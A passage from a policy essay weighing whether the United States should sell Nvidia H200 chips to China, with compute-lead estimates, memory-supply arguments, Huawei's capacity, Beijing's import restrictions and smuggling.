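In *H200*, an essay he republished for the debate over that chip, James Lewis argues from the history of American export controls. The closest precedent is the limits on powerful computers in the 1990s, which set a threshold in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Buyers got around it by combining chips below the threshold, and the government had to keep revising it as ordinary chips improved. Lewis thinks the controls also encouraged China to build its own chip industry. His other examples include American software makers, which foreign companies were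 overtaking until Washington lifted its restrictions on encryption in 1999, and Turkey, which developed its own drones after the United States refused to sell it any.

Some of Lewis's examples also show that sales can do harm. Machine tools sold to the Soviet Union in the 1980s let it make quieter submarine propellers, and China improved its rockets by launching American satellites. Lewis believes the restrictions that followed did the United States more harm than good, but he concedes that controls on the know-how for military jet engines have worked. Advanced AI chips may be more like jet engines than encryption software, since they are much harder to copy than software.

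Castro's main complaint in July 2025 was that the government had unfairly punished Nvidia by changing the rules after the company designed the H20 to comply with them. He thought officials who found the rules too weak should update them for everyone. This argument does not apply to the H200, which Castro listed among the better chips that were still restricted. He also dismissed the worry about American shortages because no American company was waiting for H20s, but Hammond signed a letter two weeks later that based the worry on shared factory capacity.

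Thompson told Huang in 2025 that limiting chips while selling China the equipment to make them is "precisely backwards", partly because chips are harder to track. He overstated China's access to that equipment, since the most advanced chipmaking machines were already off limits. Ginn likewise told TBPN that August that the real vulnerability lies in chipmaking equipment and design software, according to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia H20 export debate* (2025). The bills Hammond backed cover both chips and equipment, so he need not choose between them.

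### Where the supporters disagree

Most supporters would still keep the best chips from China. Huang told Patel that "nobody's advocating all or nothing", and in his Senate testimony of 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He therefore accepts the aim of a compute lead, though a lead of any size would satisfy that principle. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further. In *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, he says that lifting restrictions on more advanced chips would also benefit the United States in the long run.

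Supporters of the sales also disagree about the payments to the government. ITIF supported the H200 sales but called the 25% charge a mistake, because China gives its chipmakers tens of billions of dollars while Washington would be taking money from its own. The charge works against the reason for selling. If Nvidia absorbs it, the company has less to spend on research, and if Nvidia raises its prices, Huawei's chips become more attractive.

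Anton Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* reconstructs an argument based on the risk of provoking Beijing, rather than on Huawei or CUDA. Earlier controls were meant to limit China's ability to develop frontier AI. Banning a chip that is mainly useful for inference would also limit how widely China can use AI, and Beijing might react dangerously to that. A country that believes it is winning has reason to avoid that risk. Leicht does not necessarily favour the exports, and the argument is much weaker for the H200, which is also a strong training chip.

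Beijing's reluctance to buy has also divided supporters of the sales. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that four days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", and was no longer certain that the strategy would work. ITIF saw this reluctance as proof that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted, and urged the administration to demand access for American chips in trade talks. Huang told Thompson in March 2026 that he was not surprised, because China naturally wanted to develop its own technology and its industry had moved quickly while Nvidia was out of the market.

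## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

Hammond and the supporters of the sales disagree about how much compute the sales would send to China, how much that would hurt American buyers, how strong Huawei is, and whether Beijing would let the chips in. By late 2026 there was evidence on all four points.

### How far the sales would narrow the lead

In December 2025 IFP compared the AI compute that each country would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much as China. The ratio would rise to 49 if American developers made full use of Blackwell's 4-bit calculations, which neither Hopper nor Huawei chips can do. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to between 4.0 and 1.3, or between 6.7 and 2.1 with 4-bit calculations, depending on how much China buys.

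The effect of a shipment depends on its size relative to China's own production. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a million chips, nearly all of them H200s, would give China about four times the computing power of everything it could make that year. If China's own output counts as 1, the American total is 21. Those chips would raise the Chinese total to 5 and lower the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 21 to 4.2. A shipment of 50,000 would raise the Chinese total to only 1.2, leaving the ratio at about 18.

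| H200s reaching China | Chinese total (own output = 1) | American lead | Lead with full use of 4-bit calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 21 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 1.2 | 18 | 41 |
| 200,000 | 1.8 | 12 | 27 |
| 600,000 | 3.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.8 |

These figures are rough because they combine two IFP papers that may use different estimates of Chinese output, and because they assume the sales would not reduce supply to American buyers. They also cover only one year's new chips, whereas ITIF's much smaller gap refers to total capacity. But the main result would hold even if the figures were far off. If a million H200s were worth only twice China's output, they would still cut the lead from 21 times to 7 times.

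A million chips was a realistic number under American rules. IFP estimated from past sales that the volume cap in the January 2026 rule would allow between 817,000 and one million H200s and comparable AMD chips. The 879,868 approvals that Congress published fall within that range. By comparison, OpenAI had the equivalent of about two million H200s at the end of 2025.

A small shipment could still matter to the company that receives it. IFP estimated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50% more money. A server with eight H200s has less than half the processing power of one with eight B300s, so the developer needs 2.25 times as many servers. The extra networking needed to connect them accounts for about half of the added cost.

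Hammond's fear was therefore well founded for sales near the licensed volume. Sales in the tens of thousands would barely change the national lead.

### Whether a chip for China costs America one

The letter Hammond signed in July 2025 argued that more chips for China would mean fewer for the United States. IFP later estimated that the United States would lose more computing power than China gained. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM3E memory, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, carries eight of the same stacks. If the supply of this memory limits how many chips can be made, each H200 takes the place of three-quarters of a B200. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion. For each H200 sold to China, the United States would therefore lose about 3,375 trillion operations per second (0.75 × 4,500), or 1.7 times what China gains.

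IFP presents this as the maximum loss. The estimate assumes that suppliers cannot make any more HBM3E and that Nvidia would otherwise have used the memory in B200s for American customers. There is good evidence that supply was tight. All three major memory makers had sold out their 2026 production, and TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre production was three times its capacity. In early March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips to meet American demand, which suggests that the two chips compete for capacity.

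The argument is much weaker for H200s that Nvidia had already made. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and few customers seemed to want them. Sales of the H100 and H200 outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so the chips were still useful. Some American buyers might also have wanted them at the $27,000 price reportedly offered to Chinese customers. IFP judged the public evidence of diversion from existing stock to be weak.

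Nvidia then made about 250,000 more H200s between January and early March 2026. At IFP's maximum rate, those cost American customers about 190,000 B200s.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, rejects the whole argument. He says Nvidia can make both the H200 and the Vera Rubin because they have separate supply chains, with different TSMC processes, packaging and generations of memory. He adds that the 25% tariff already gives Nvidia a reason to favour American customers.

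But Howell compares the H200 only with the Vera Rubin, while the 1.7 estimate concerns the B200, which uses the same memory stacks as the H200. The two supply chains he describes also overlap. According to IFP, TSMC's processes share 85 to 90% of their tools, and the two largest memory makers use the same production process for both generations of memory chip. Howell himself writes that Nvidia is "prioritizing capacity" for newer chips, which would be unnecessary if the H200 used none of that capacity.

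He has a better case in the longer run. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping Vera Rubin systems to several cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). As Vera Rubin replaces Blackwell, fewer American chips will need the H200's exact type of memory, and the competition will depend on how quickly suppliers can convert their factories.

The evidence favours Hammond's side for newly made chips, though the real loss is probably below the maximum. If all million H200s in the earlier example were new and each caused the maximum loss, the American total would fall from 21 to about 14, and the lead would fall from 4.2 to 2.8.

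### Whether the sales would hold Huawei back

Huawei's chips are worse than the H200, but not by a huge margin on paper. IFP found that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, and 50% more memory bandwidth. Per dollar, its advantages shrink to 16% and 32%. The practical gap is larger because Huawei's software often malfunctions, especially in big clusters. Huawei did not plan to have a chip that matched the H200 until the end of 2027.

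Huawei's main weakness is volume. IFP expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2% of American production, because China can make few advanced processors and little high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast rapid growth from a low base, with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC making 2.75 times as many Huawei processors in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

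These estimates are hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's claim that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. If a million H200s have four times the computing power of all the chips China makes in a year, China's yearly output is equivalent to about 250,000 H200s, or 330,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huang may have been counting several years of production or including weaker chips.

If Huawei is as productive as Huang suggests, the sales do less damage, but the United States also has a smaller lead to protect. If China made the equivalent of a million 910Cs a year and the American total stayed the same, the lead would be about 7 with no sales and 3 with sales of a million H200s. The sales would then cut the lead by just over half, compared with four-fifths when it falls from 21 to 4.2.

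In August 2026 James reported that Chinese chips already dominated the Chinese market, which fits Huang's warning about losing it. But local chips can dominate a market that Beijing largely closes to imports without meeting its demand. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if Huawei could supply enough good chips, so H200 imports would probably have come on top of Huawei's sales rather than replaced them.

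American sales also did not weaken Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 after Washington agreed to license it, and restricted the H200 after Washington approved it. Beijing also pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei. According to IFP, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result, even though it owned Nvidia chips. Selling H200s to Chinese developers will not stop them from improving Huawei's software if they have to do so anyway.

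Howell argues that American controls made China speed up its chip programme. He may be right about the controls that began in 2022, but lifting them would not necessarily slow the programme down.

The supporters are right that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The total list price was more than $35 billion. These orders also suggest that Nvidia can keep some of its Chinese customers without selling them the H200.

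On balance, the evidence is against the claim that H200 sales would hold Huawei back in the near term. The long-term value of keeping Chinese developers on CUDA is less clear, because Beijing has not allowed enough sales to test it.

### Whether China wanted the chips

Chinese companies wanted the H200 much more than their government did. They had reportedly ordered more than two million by January 2026, according to IFP. Beijing halted those orders that month, and Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter. When David Sacks said in December 2025 that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips", he therefore described Beijing's policy more accurately than Chinese companies' demand.

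Nvidia stopped making H200s for China in early March, then restarted within weeks when Huang said Beijing had given its approval. Few had arrived by July, when Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that exports were "minimal". He was describing exports to both Hong Kong and the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

That month The Information reported that Beijing would let some companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, a tenth of what the United States allowed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted both companies to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. They could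 use Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the city lacks the electricity to run the chips.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries. If Kessler's testimony and the Reuters figure are both right, almost the whole stockpile built up in under four months.

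The official deliveries probably come to a few tens of thousands of chips, so their effect on the compute lead is near the 50,000 row of the table. If Beijing let in the Hong Kong stock, the effect would move to the 600,000 row, so it can now narrow the lead substantially without any new decision in Washington. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its November forecast for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

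### Hammond's December 2025 post

China's leaders blocked most of the H200s, which Hammond had hoped for but not counted on. He deserves credit for seeing the possibility, but the outcome also shows that he underrated it. The refusal doesn't much help the case made by supporters of the sales either, because it denied Nvidia most of the sales that were supposed to keep China dependent.

Hammond's claim that the sales had "zero upside" remains largely untested because few of the chips reached China. The United States gained little from the sales, mostly for that reason.

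Hammond also predicted that Chinese chipmakers would strip the HBM3E from H200s and put it into Huawei's chips. The shipment figures don't show whether this happened, because they cover only who received some of the chips. He was right that China is short of this memory. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong contain 3.6 million stacks, enough for 450,000 B200s, so even a one-off supply could be valuable if chipmakers could remove the stacks intact.

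The known deliveries do not fit his prediction well, because they went to internet companies that need the chips for their own models. At October 2026 prices, breaking up a working H200 for its memory would also be an expensive way to build a weaker Huawei chip. Reverse engineering is the more plausible part of his prediction, since a state-backed chipmaker might still take H200s apart to learn how the memory works, and would need only a few.

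### Smuggling and rented data centres

The 21-fold lead assumes no smuggling. If smuggled chips added as much as China's own output, the Chinese total would double and the lead would fall to about 10 before any legal sales. A million H200s would then reduce the lead to 3.5. Smuggling therefore supports the argument that a ban achieves less than Hammond hopes, and it also reduces the effect of each legal sale on the lead.

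But the October prices suggest that restrictions still make chips scarce in China. Blackwell servers cost even more than H200 servers, at over 20 million yuan each. If smuggling could meet demand, buyers would not pay so much. The high prices also give smugglers a strong incentive, which supports Hammond's call for better enforcement.

Enforcement was tightening by late 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, so they now need a licence to buy advanced American technology. The government suspected them of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion in its filing, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*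 (2026).

Rented data centres also weaken the case for selling H200s, because a developer who rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is still using CUDA. Washington can later cut off access to a rented chip, but not to one in a Chinese data centre, and a Chinese chipmaker cannot take a rented chip apart. For Hammond, renting still narrows the lead, since a model trained abroad is just as useful to the company that owns it. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses that problem, but it may encourage Chinese companies to press Beijing to release the H200s in Hong Kong.
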